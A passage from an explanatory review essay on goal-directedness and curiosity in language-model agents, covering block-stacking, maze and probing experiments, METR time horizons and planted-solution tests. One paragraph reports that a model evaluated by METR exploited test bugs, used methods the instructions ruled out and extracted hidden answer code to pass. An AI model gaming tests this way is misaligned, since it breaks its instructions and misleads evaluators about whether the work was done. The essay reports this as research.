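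2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from the recorded ones.
3. Choose the two blocks that now look tallest, and note how tall a tower they really make.

The average is the height the model should reach if it measures as carefully in the larger task as in the smaller one. For the other tasks, the simulation combined the model's errors in listing, evaluating, choosing and building. R_full therefore accounts for small errors that add up. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time, even if it is fully goal-directed.

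### Too few measurements

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested three models from Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash), three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Most didn't make full use of their abilities, which would have given them a goal-directedness score of 1. All eight scored below 1 on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were close enough that chance could explain the difference. Several models reached 1 on Cognitive Effort, where the prompt gave them the block heights.

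The models fell short mainly because they measured too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when it only had to report a height. In one attempt at the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got readings between 5.26 and 11.32 cm. Three were above 10 cm, so they must have been too high. The model wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block but would proceed for now, and it built a worse arrangement than it could have.

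An agent can take fewer measurements and still build the best tower, because it can find the two tallest blocks without knowing exactly how short the others are. In an Information Gathering run, the same model measured two short-looking blocks once each and two tall-looking ones four times each, and built the best possible tower. GD allows for this by scoring the tower rather than the measurements. But the height differences GD must detect are small. With three blocks, perfect choices give towers only 1.25 cm taller on average than random ones.

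How fully the models used their abilities varied between parts of a task. None did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness (GD) on it, meaning they built about as well in the larger task as when building was all they had to do. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when tested on building alone but did no better than the other models in the larger task, so their GD was lower.

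The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues also compared this ranking with two simpler signs of persistence: whether a model would rebuild a tower of 15 blocks after it fell, and how many measurements it took when estimating a single height. Both gave similar rankings, except that some of the Gemini models were out of place. For the number of measurements, the trend is clear in the medians but much weaker in the means, because the weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, a kind of persistence that resembles habit more than pursuit of a goal.

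Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when prompted to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. The effect was largest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, its towers were far shorter than Everitt and colleagues expected from its measuring ability. This is a little surprising because its average goal-directedness (GD) on that task was close to 1.

### Unable or unwilling

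GD counts the whole gap between R_actual and R_full as unwillingness. This is correct only if the subtasks cover every ability that the larger task requires. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that the model understands how the subtasks fit together, since otherwise a low score might reflect poor planning. They also assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. If a model underused its abilities on the small tasks too, R_full would be too low and its GD too high. To draw conclusions about tasks that can't be divided neatly into subtasks, they have to assume that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. The similar rankings give this assumption some support, but all the tasks involved blocks.

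The models' written reasoning shows that they nearly always had the right plan, although the prompts for the two-tower tasks had to nudge them to consider more than their first idea. To check whether the models just do worse in long conversations, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, then asked for the tower. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the work themselves, so the length of the conversation doesn't explain most of the gap. However, the researchers were now deciding what the models should do next, and the models may lack the ability to decide that themselves.

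Other researchers do classify goal-directedness as an ability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language-model agents fail, reports that agents often fail a whole task even when they carry out most of its steps correctly, and treats this as a limit on how well their skills combine. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) lists four capabilities that an agent needs to pursue a goal, including checking its work and keeping track of the main goal when a smaller obstacle gets in the way. Under that scheme, Gemini 1.5 Pro's single round of measurements would be a failure of capability, although Everitt and colleagues count it as a lack of goal-directedness.

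We could test this by telling the model to measure every block ten times before building. If its towers then reached R_full, it must have been able to combine measuring and building all along, because the instruction doesn't give it a new skill. If they didn't, the gap would look more like an inability. But the instruction also specifies how many measurements are enough, so a model that improved might have lacked judgement rather than effort. Gemini 1.5 Pro had enough judgement to write that it should measure again, so I find that log more persuasive than the measurement counts, though it is only one log.

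An agent may also hold back because it is pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with careful measuring. They compare this to people and animals, who always weigh an explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy. An agent with a low GD for building towers could therefore still be strongly directed at finishing quickly.

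*Just Do It!?* (2025) also separates trying from succeeding. It tested agents that operate a computer on tasks where pursuing the request would be unsafe, unreliable or impossible, and scored whether each agent intended to pursue it anyway and whether it succeeded. On average, the agents showed this intention 80.8% of the time. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-11B, completed only 21.1% and 17.7% of the tasks, which the paper attributes to limited ability rather than better judgement. These results are compatible with the block experiments, because an agent can be too ready to attempt a task and still do it carelessly.

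The eight models in the block experiments are now several generations old. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, but these often made up the program's replies instead of waiting for them, so systematic testing was difficult. No one seems to have published a replication with newer models or reasoning models, so we don't know whether today's agents would measure the blocks more carefully.

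### Finding the way to a goal

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B in a simpler task. The model sees a map made of text symbols showing its own position, the goal, the walls and the open squares. It has to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one step at a time. Because OpenAI has released the model's weights, the researchers could also examine its activations.

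The maps ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to dense mazes. Arghal and colleagues made ten maps for each combination of size and density, 300 in all, and ran the model ten times on each. They kept its reasoning effort low, because at higher settings it sometimes failed to finish reasoning about the large mazes.

The researchers showed the model the whole map because its failures were hard to interpret when part of the map was hidden. On those partly hidden maps, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps unnecessarily, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it already knew about. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends. Both models reasoned almost entirely about the next step and hardly at all about where they had been. An observer can't easily tell whether an agent that behaves this way has stopped pursuing the goal or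 has lost track of the maze.

With the whole map visible, GPT-OSS-20B chose a best step 97% of the time on the smallest maps and 79% on the largest. It always did so on open floors, but only 67% of the time in the densest mazes. We would expect this pattern from an agent that is trying to reach the goal and finds some maps harder than others.

It is also what we might expect from an agent with a useful habit, like the mouse that got its cheese by always turning left. Arghal and colleagues tested for such habits by reflecting each map, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing it, or swapping the start and the goal. These changes alter the steps of the shortest route but not its length. None of them made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance, and the measured effects were small. A habit of moving in one direction therefore can't explain the model's success.

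### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues then added a key and a locked door. When the door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key in every run, opened the door and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal steps went towards it. They suggest that the model may have learned from its training data that keys usually lead to progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt.

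This resembles the outcome devaluation test, since removing the door makes the key worthless. The model's collection rate fell from 100% to 17%, which suggests that it mostly collected the key as a means to the goal. The remaining 17% looks more like habit. But the prompt also included instructions on how keys and doors work, with emphasis on the need to pick up the key before opening a door. Some of the detours may have come from following those instructions too literally, without any influence from games.

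The 75% figure is less striking than it sounds. The model chose a best step about 97% of the time on these maps, so mistakes towards the key made up only about 2% of its steps. A random mistake would also often go that way, since on an open floor two of the four directions usually bring the model closer to any given square.

Another set of maps had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with the 50% we would expect if it had no preference between the routes. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it, but there were about 100 runs of each kind, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

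### Reading the map from the model's activations

To find out what the model represents, Arghal and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some piece of information from a network's activations. They recorded activations just before the model started reasoning and just after it finished. They then trained a probe to predict, from the activations and a square's coordinates, whether that square held the model, the goal, a wall or open floor. Applying the probe to every square gives a decoded map.

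| What the probes recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The type of each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| The next step | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |

The decoded map was blurred. The probe nearly always labelled the true goal square as the goal, but it often gave its neighbours the same label. Its top prediction was on average less than two squares from the true position, even on the largest maps, but it was worse at finding walls. A probe that could only take weighted sums of the activations did much worse than one with a hidden layer (39.1% against 75.7% on 11-by-11 maps), so the model doesn't seem to store the map in a simple form.

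As the model reasons, information about the map becomes harder to recover and information about the next step becomes easier to recover. Another probe predicted the next ten steps at once. Before the model began reasoning, the probe got all of the first five steps right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a low baseline because routes often continue in the same direction for several steps, so guessing a straight line would also beat it.

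The probe might also have computed a route itself from the positions of the model and the goal. Arghal and colleagues tested this with probes of three sizes, reasoning that larger ones should be better at solving mazes. The largest did no better overall than the middle one, which is some evidence against this explanation, though larger probes can also be harder to train.

They then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given its blurred map. About 58% of the steps that were wrong on the real map would have been right on the decoded one. They infer that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is again the distinction between ability and willingness, and in principle it is a good way to draw it, since someone who walks to the wrong address may still want to visit her friend.

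But I don't think the 58% establishes this. A wrong step will sometimes be right on a slightly different map by chance, especially on open floors, where there are often two best steps. The model's steps also matched the real map more often than the decoded one (87% against 82.5% on average). Of the steps that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right on the real one, depending on the map's size. The model must therefore have been using information the probe missed, and some of the apparent errors in its picture of the maze may come from the probe.

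### Knowing where the goal is

Even if the probe had recovered the goal's position perfectly, we would know only that the model's activations contain that information, not that the model was trying to reach the goal. The prompt includes a map with the goal marked G, and a model that had to count the walls, or stay as far from G as possible, might represent G's position just as clearly.

One could check this by giving the model the same maps with different instructions. If a feature of its activations appeared when it had to reach G and disappeared when it had to avoid G or count walls, that feature would be a better candidate for a goal than the position of G. We would still need to show that the feature affects what the model does.

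Arghal and colleagues took a step in this direction by transplanting activations. They prepared pairs of maps that differed only in the position of the model or the goal, and kept the pairs where the model chose the correct step on both maps and those steps differed. They then ran the model on one map while replacing some of its activations with those from the other. Replacing activations at a single layer never changed the model's step in 456 attempts. Replacing them at every layer, either at the symbols for the map or just before the answer, did change the step, but that is close to showing the model the other map.

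The model's behaviour alone shows that the goal's position affects its steps, because the steps change when someone moves the goal. The transplants didn't identify which internal representation is responsible. The information the probes recover at one layer may be a by-product that the model doesn't use there, or the model may keep copies elsewhere that override the transplant. Someone who shares Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts about reading goals from a network's internals could still accept that the probes recover a position.

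### Tasks that take people sixteen hours

Agents now complete much longer tasks than stacking blocks or crossing mazes. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures this with the time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. To calculate it, METR estimates each task's length as the time a human expert would need, then fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

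In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours and reports that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

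Success on tasks like these is still good evidence of sustained performance. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. An agent that reacted only to the latest message, ignoring what it was supposed to be fixing, would be unlikely to finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. But an agent might recover from a mistake because it is more skilled or because it is less inclined to give up.

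Suppose one agent always does its best but has the skill to complete only half of all 16-hour tasks, while another has the skill to complete all of them but abandons half. Both have a horizon of 16 hours, so we can't distinguish them by horizon alone. If acting at random never completes a task, the first agent has a GD of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 and the second 0.5 / 1 = 0.5.

However, a success rate puts a lower limit on GD. No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so if random action scores zero, an agent's GD is at least as high as its success rate. For example, an agent that completes 95% of one-hour tasks must be using at least 95% of its ability on them. At its horizon, where it completes half the tasks, its GD could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. On tasks it almost always fails, we can infer very little from its success rate about whether it is trying.

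Repeated attempts can help show whether an agent fails because it lacks the ability. METR runs each agent six times on every task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When results are mixed, the agent can complete the task, so its failures aren't due to a complete lack of ability, but they could be due to lack of effort or to bad luck, such as an unfortunate first guess. When it always fails, it may lack the ability or give up in the same way each time.

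METR tries to get the best performance from each agent before measuring it. Its staff choose the software that connects the model to its tools, fix problems that cause failures unrelated to ability, and check that the agent has enough computing budget. That makes sense for estimating ability, but an agent might be less thorough for an ordinary user.

Repetitive work might give the most direct sign of unused ability, but METR deliberately leaves it out. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. *OS-Marathon* (2026) tests agents on long series of similar office jobs, such as processing insurance claims from several documents. Even agents that could complete each job correctly in isolation failed to keep going through the whole series. Because they already had the skill for the next claim, their failure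 looks more like Everitt's gap than failure on a hard programming task does. The agents may still have been unable to keep track of a long list, or they may have gradually departed from the goal during the long run, which is called goal drift.

METR has since introduced longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Longer tasks should make the horizon easier to measure for strong agents, but failed attempts will be just as ambiguous.

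A capable, persistent agent can also pursue something other than the task it was given. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited bugs in the tests or used methods that the instructions ruled out. In one case it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon was more than twenty times longer when such attempts counted as successes rather than failures, and METR considers neither figure reliable. Finding hidden code takes skill and some determination, but the model seems to have applied them to getting a passing score, which the people who wrote the instructions meant only as a sign that it had done the work.

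## Do language-model agents find their own problems?

GPT-5.6 Sol uncovered the hidden code while working on an assigned task, whereas problem-finding starts with something nobody asked about. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to speed up a slow website, and the server's logs show that pages load fastest when the site has the most visitors, the opposite of what one would expect. The agent might overlook the pattern, or mention it and go back to compressing images. Or it might investigate, either because the explanation could help it speed up the site or because the pattern is odd.

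A language model can write about curiosity regardless of how it then behaves, so asking an agent whether it is curious wouldn't tell us much. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) proposes a stricter test. Its co-authors include Schmidhuber, who built some of the first curiosity rewards.

### Five conditions for curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues begin with the fact that a language model's weights stay the same after training, so the same text always produces the same probabilities for the next word. As an agent works, only its context window changes, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. A programmer can make the agent's output more varied by adding randomness or by generating many answers and keeping the best, but neither method makes the agent better at predicting the world. They call this stochastic exploration, and reserve the word "curious"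 for agents whose predictions improve and guide what they do next.

The predictions could be stored outside the language model, in a list of hypotheses or a database, so Amayuelas and colleagues apply their conditions to the whole system.

| Condition | What the agent must do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Get a prediction before each action and score it against what happens |
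| Update from interaction | Predict better because of what it has just observed | Compare its errors on new cases with those of a copy that didn't receive the observations |
| Act to learn | Choose actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions | Offer actions that are about equally useful for the task. It should prefer the more informative one, and lose this preference when the curiosity signal is removed |
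| Retain the improvement | Keep what it has learned beyond the context window | Clear the context but keep the stored memory, and its accuracy should survive. Clear both, and it should not |
| Choose what to investigate | Decide for itself what to try to predict | None |

An agent that meets the first four conditions is curious, even if somebody else chose the subject. The fifth condition is necessary only for open-ended curiosity.

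To apply the second test to the website, we could let the agent run 20 experiments on a copy of the site and withhold the results from another copy of the agent. If the first agent predicts new cases much better than the second, its improvement came from the experiments and not from what the model had read about web servers during training. For the third test, we could offer two experiments that require the same resources and are equally likely to reveal a way to speed up the site. If the agent can already predict the result of one, it should run the other.

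The fourth condition seems too strict as a requirement for curiosity. A man with amnesia who forgets every conversation can still be curious during one. The condition makes more sense as a requirement for an interest, because an agent can't keep returning to one kind of problem unless something lasts from one occasion to the next.

Amayuelas and colleagues propose these tests but do not run them on any agent. They judge existing systems from the builders' published designs. When the relevant computation might be hidden inside a network, they say only that nobody has shown that the system is curious.

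### Four systems judged by their designs

Voyager plays the building game Minecraft. It writes short programs to carry out tasks, stores the ones that work and retrieves them for similar tasks. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that its memory grows through interaction, but no part of Voyager predicts what the game will do and scores the prediction, so it can't choose actions based on what it would learn from them. In their view, Voyager changes how it acts on its existing beliefs.

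The AI Scientist, built by Sakana AI, generates hypotheses, runs experiments and writes papers about them. It chooses its own subgoals, such as which idea to test next. Amayuelas and colleagues count this as real inquiry but say it does not meet the fifth condition, because people supply the problem area and the standard of success, and both stay fixed.

The system in *WorldLLM* (2025) does better on these conditions. It keeps a set of natural-language hypotheses about how a simulated world responds to actions, and revises them as results come in. It has no task reward, and signals from the hypotheses alone determine what it does. It therefore meets the first four conditions without any change to the language model's weights. It doesn't meet the fifth, because a person specified the world that the hypotheses describe.

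WorldLLM worked best when its reward was prediction error, which keeps an agent watching a noisy television because the noise stays unpredictable. Amayuelas and colleagues count seeking prediction error as a way of acting to learn. But in a world with a random screen, an agent like this could qualify on its design and still fail their behavioural test, because it would prefer the screen to something more informative. The behavioural test seems a better guide than the design to whether an agent acts to learn.

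*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to choosing what to investigate. The system starts with a dataset but no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis and rates how likely it is to be true. The system then tests the hypothesis on the data and has the model rate it again. The reward is the size of the change between the two ratings, and the system uses these rewards to decide which branches of a tree of hypotheses to pursue.

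In a simplified example, the model might give a hypothesis a probability of 80% before the test and 10% afterwards, which is an information gain of 1.65 bits. If the probability instead rose from 80% to 90%, the gain would be only 0.05 bits, so AutoDiscovery would have more reason to continue the line of inquiry in the first case.

Agarwal and colleagues tried this on 21 real datasets from fields such as biology, economics and finance. With the same budget, AutoDiscovery made 5–29% more discoveries that surprised the language model than competing methods did. It was built to find such results, so it is more telling that two-thirds of its discoveries also surprised experts in the field. A surprising result can still be trivial or come from a mistake in the analysis. AutoDiscovery also can't reject a dataset as the wrong one to study, just as Simon's program couldn't select a table of planetary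 orbits as worth studying.

Some methods described as curiosity instead reward a language model for unusual output. Amayuelas and colleagues reject these under the first condition, because the reward depends on the model's own text. An agent that writes ten original theories about the website learns nothing about it until it tests one.

### Learning within the context window

The best reply to Amayuelas and colleagues is that language models already learn while they work. If an agent runs 30 experiments on the website and the results accumulate in its context, it may predict the next result much better than it did the first. Researchers call this in-context learning, and some describe it as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model infers from the examples which of many possible situations it is in.

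Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can satisfy the first two conditions, but say it does not satisfy the other two by itself, because nothing makes the agent choose the experiments that would teach it most, and the agent loses what it learned when the results drop out of its context window.

The point about memory is hard to dispute for an agent that saves nothing, but the point about choosing experiments is less secure. Training that rewards an agent for finding bugs might also teach it to run the test that best separates the possible causes, because this finds bugs sooner. The agent would then be acting to learn, even if only to finish the task. We can't tell whether a model does this just from knowing that its weights are fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues claim that current agents merely sample, but by their own rule about hidden computation, they should say only that nobody has shown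 an agent choosing tests this way.

In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) tried to make the missing connection between in-context learning and action. They trained a network to predict observations in many randomly generated worlds, then froze it so that it could learn about a new world only through its context. They then trained a separate policy to choose what to observe, rewarding it for observations that helped the frozen network predict later ones.

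Let ρ be the frozen network's probability for an observation. The reward for the observation s_t is

r_t = Σ [ log ρ(s_t′ | everything before it) − log ρ(s_t′ | the same, with s_t hidden) ],

where the sum runs over all the later observations s_t′. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The first toss shows which kind it is. With that toss in its context, the network is certain of the second toss, but without it the network gives each result a probability of one half. The first toss therefore earns 1 bit. The second earns nothing, because the network already knew what the coin was. If the network knows that a coin is fair, no toss helps it to predict another, and the reward is zero from the start.

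Elmoznino and colleagues prove that the average reward approaches the true information gain as the record gets longer, if the result of each action depends only on the action and on fixed facts about the world. Many scientific experiments meet this condition. If the agent's actions or the passage of time change the world, the proof does not apply, and the researchers show that no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions can equal the information gain in every environment.

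We can see why from a boat that drifts one metre left or right at random every minute. The agent knows how the boat moves and saw it a minute ago. Without the current sighting, the boat's next position could be two metres to the left of where the agent last saw it, the same place, or two metres to the right, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, which is an uncertainty of 1.5 bits. With the current sighting, there are only two equally likely positions, an uncertainty of 1 bit. The agent therefore earns half a bit per sighting on average, and could keep earning it by watching the boat forever, although it has nothing left to learn about how the boat moves.

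The experiments used three worlds where the proof holds. In the first, the policy chose where to measure an unknown surface, some tiles of which gave noisy readings. The second was the code-breaking game Mastermind. In the third, the policy had to discover how six potions transform 108 kinds of stone. The second and third worlds also had noisy versions, in which one colour or one kind of stone gave random results.

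A policy rewarded for surprise did well in Mastermind and with the stones when there was no noise. In all three noisy worlds it did worse than a policy that chose at random, because it sought out the noise. The new reward worked well in every world, as did a related one based on learning progress. On the unknown surface, policies trained with either reward did as well as one trained directly on how accurately its measurements revealed the surface.

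These experiments show that in-context learning can drive curious behaviour when somebody builds a reward around it. Ordinary language-model agents have no such reward, and they tend to work where the guarantee doesn't hold, since each change an agent makes to the website affects what its next change will do. The theorem doesn't quantify the resulting error, so the reward might still be useful there. But Elmoznino and colleagues trained a small network for each world, and warn that large general-purpose models often give poorly calibrated predictions.

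### Solutions in plain sight

An agent has to notice something unexpected before it can investigate it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by leaving the complete solution to a task where the agent was likely to come across it. In two benchmarks, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In the third, it was a command that the help text described as returning the complete solution.

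They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that they had trained further, with ten attempts at each task.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Solution appeared in the agent's context | Agent opened or ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 53–98% | 6–17% |
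| AppWorld | Everyday jobs such as managing emails and calendars | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the note in 97.5% of its runs and used the command in 0.5%. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore the solutions they find in most runs, but on Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and the retrained Command A used the file in about 63% of the runs in which they saw it. We calculated that figure by dividing the share of runs in which they used the file by the share in which they saw it.

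An agent might ignore the file because it suspects a trap or thinks that using it would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to review what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 itself wrote after seeing a solution and not using it. The review found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and at most 5% in which an agent said it preferred its own approach. In more than 96% of these runs on SWE-Bench, the agent never mentioned the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in passing and carried on in 45% of such runs. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because a model may have learned to leave such files alone without writing down a reason.

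The name of the file made little difference. On SWE-Bench, agents opened a file with a name marking it as the one to read first in 7% of runs, and one called "SOLUTION.sh" in 8%. But the agents could use the solutions. When Engländer and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b to find and run the file, it did so in 95% of runs, and its success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 56% to 82%. A message asking the agent to consider whether anything it had just seen might be relevant raised its use of the file from 37% to 53%.

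Agents used the solution more often when they reasoned for longer. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used it in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. Giving an agent a tool for editing files made it less likely to open the solution, perhaps because it went straight to editing. Telling it to investigate every file made it more likely to open the solution, and also raised its success rate on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions, from 40% to 44.5%. Following up unexpected information therefore seems useful even when there is no planted answer to find. Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of extra training to encourage this behaviour, but none worked.

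They call what the agents lack "environmental curiosity". But an agent that cared only about its assigned task would also have had good reason to open the file. Ignoring it looks more like what agents with low GD scores did when they built towers without measuring the blocks properly. To test for problem-driven behaviour, we would have to plant something odd that had nothing to do with the task. For example, we could ask an agent to tidy a folder of web server logs, give it more time than it needed, and see whether it looked into why the site was fastest when it was busiest.

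Newer agents may also notice more. GPT-5.6 Sol found the hidden code in METR's tests, but an agent can search hard for a way to pass a test without being curious about anything else.

### Agents that choose what to do

If agents rarely leave an assigned task to follow something odd, we might learn more by letting them choose their own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a cognitive science experiment in which participants decide which goals to pursue. It compared people with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained to imitate people in psychology experiments.

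People explored gradually and learned to achieve various goals, and their choices varied from person to person. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly. Behaviour differed between models but varied little across runs of the same model. Having the models reason step by step or act as a particular kind of person helped only slightly.

The models that kept using one solution did the opposite of agents guided by learning progress. A robot guided this way leaves a goal once it has mastered it, and MAGELLAN does the same with thousands of goals. The lack of variety would matter in research too, because scientists cover many problems partly by disagreeing about which are interesting. A hundred copies of one model might all work on the same problem. But these results come from one controlled task, and Molinaro and colleagues say the findings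 still need to be confirmed in practical settings.

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes an agent that invents tasks in ordinary language. The agent was built on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and could read and write files and run code. At the start of each run, it proposed a task or adapted one from the user. It then tried to solve the task and stored a summary for later runs.

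The agent solved the tasks it set itself very well, but most were unambitious. Left alone, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker, a prime-number checker and several programs to recognise perfect and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that exercises like these are common in the text such models are trained on. The agent sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task and set itself the same one again. It explored its files only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often read the same ones repeatedly. When a user asked for something more original, it adjusted its next task but didn't save the advice, so the effect soon wore off.

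Nachkov and colleagues cite Voyager as an earlier agent that generates its own goals. An agent can therefore set itself tasks without choosing them for what it would learn. A programmer can even put the word "curious" in the prompt, as Nachkov and colleagues did, without giving the agent any way to tell which tasks would teach it something. However, Qwen3-4B is much smaller than the models companies sell as agents, and the study describes what one agent did, without a score or comparison group.

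In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) used larger models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and o3. Whenever an agent finished a response, a program restarted it with its earlier messages and thoughts. The agent could store memories and write to the operator, who usually wrote only in reply. Szeider reports that the agents spontaneously showed "meta-cognitive patterns", or thinking about thinking.

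The set-up may have encouraged this. The prompt describes the agent as autonomous and designed for "continuous exploration", and calls its final response in each cycle a private note to itself. An agent that keeps rereading its own thoughts in an empty environment has little else to write about. To learn what it would choose to investigate, we should give it data to explore, such as a year of a website's logs or a collection of old weather records.

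A software engineer's informal report suggests that models also tend to return to the same projects. In the essay *AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, changkun describes giving agents an empty computer and telling them to decide what to do. Changkun reports that, over many restarts, Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by a few simple rules, and OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do list app. The essay is a lead for researchers to follow up rather than a controlled study, because it doesn't give the number of restarts and the results weren't independently checked.

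### Interests or habits of the training data

changkun reads these projects as samples from what the models learned in training. To-do apps appear in countless programming tutorials, so a model with no other information might well produce one. The Game of Life is also familiar to programmers, though changkun thinks it less common than the to-do app, and suggests that Claude's training gave it a leaning towards systems that organise themselves.

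Repetition is weaker evidence of an interest than it seems, because sampling at a low temperature can exaggerate a model's slight preference. At a temperature of T, the program raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one word determines the project, and the model gives "game" a probability of 50%, "app" 30% and "essay" 20%. At a temperature of 0.2, "game" comes up 92% of the time, and at zero it always does. Szeider used 0.2 for the Claude models, 0.1 for o3 and zero for GPT-5. Several runs that begin the same way at these settings are therefore little better evidence than one.

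A choice can come from training and still express an interest. People's interests come from their parents, schools and genes, and we don't call a woman's love of chess fake because her father taught her to play. A tendency's origin matters less than how it changes in new circumstances, just as we can't tell from a rat's history of lever-pressing whether it still wants the food.

We could adapt the devaluation test to distinguish an interest from a habit. If an agent keeps building the Game of Life, we could put a finished version on the computer before it starts. An agent interested in such systems might study the program, try different rules or ask a question it could help answer, while an agent with a habit would be more likely to build the same thing again. We could also give two copies of the agent different experiences and see whether their later choices diverge. They would if the copies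 were developing interests and not just expressing a shared preference.

changkun's essay contains a hint of what such a test might find. Without guidance, Claude kept adding shallow features to its simulation. When changkun advised it to spend about 80% of its effort on improving what it had and 20% on exploring, it went further into the subject, moving from the standard rules to more complex ones and then to simulations in continuous space. If this result is reliable, the model could pursue one theme in depth, but it needed somebody to tell it how to divide its time.

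*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a more promising agent, Eko, which generates its own activities in an unfamiliar simulated world. At one point Eko asked whether a block thrown in mid-jump would inherit Eko's upward speed. It jumped and threw a block from the top of the jump, then threw another from the ground with the same settings. The first went much higher. Eko then climbed to a summit and threw from there, setting a height record for its world.

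This looks much more like problem-finding than writing another leap-year checker does. Eko posed a question about its surroundings, compared two cases that differed in the relevant way, and used the answer to try something harder. Its developers report that such activities show the behavioural signs of play and expand what Eko can do later, which would bear on whether Eko updates from interaction and retains the improvement. We still need to know how often Eko does this, how much its instructions encourage it, and whether it prefers an informative throw to an equally easy one whose result it can predict.

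### Six days on an open question

Most research lies between an assigned task and complete freedom. Somebody sets a broad question, and the researcher has to keep finding narrower problems worth solving. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether an agent could do this. They used questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

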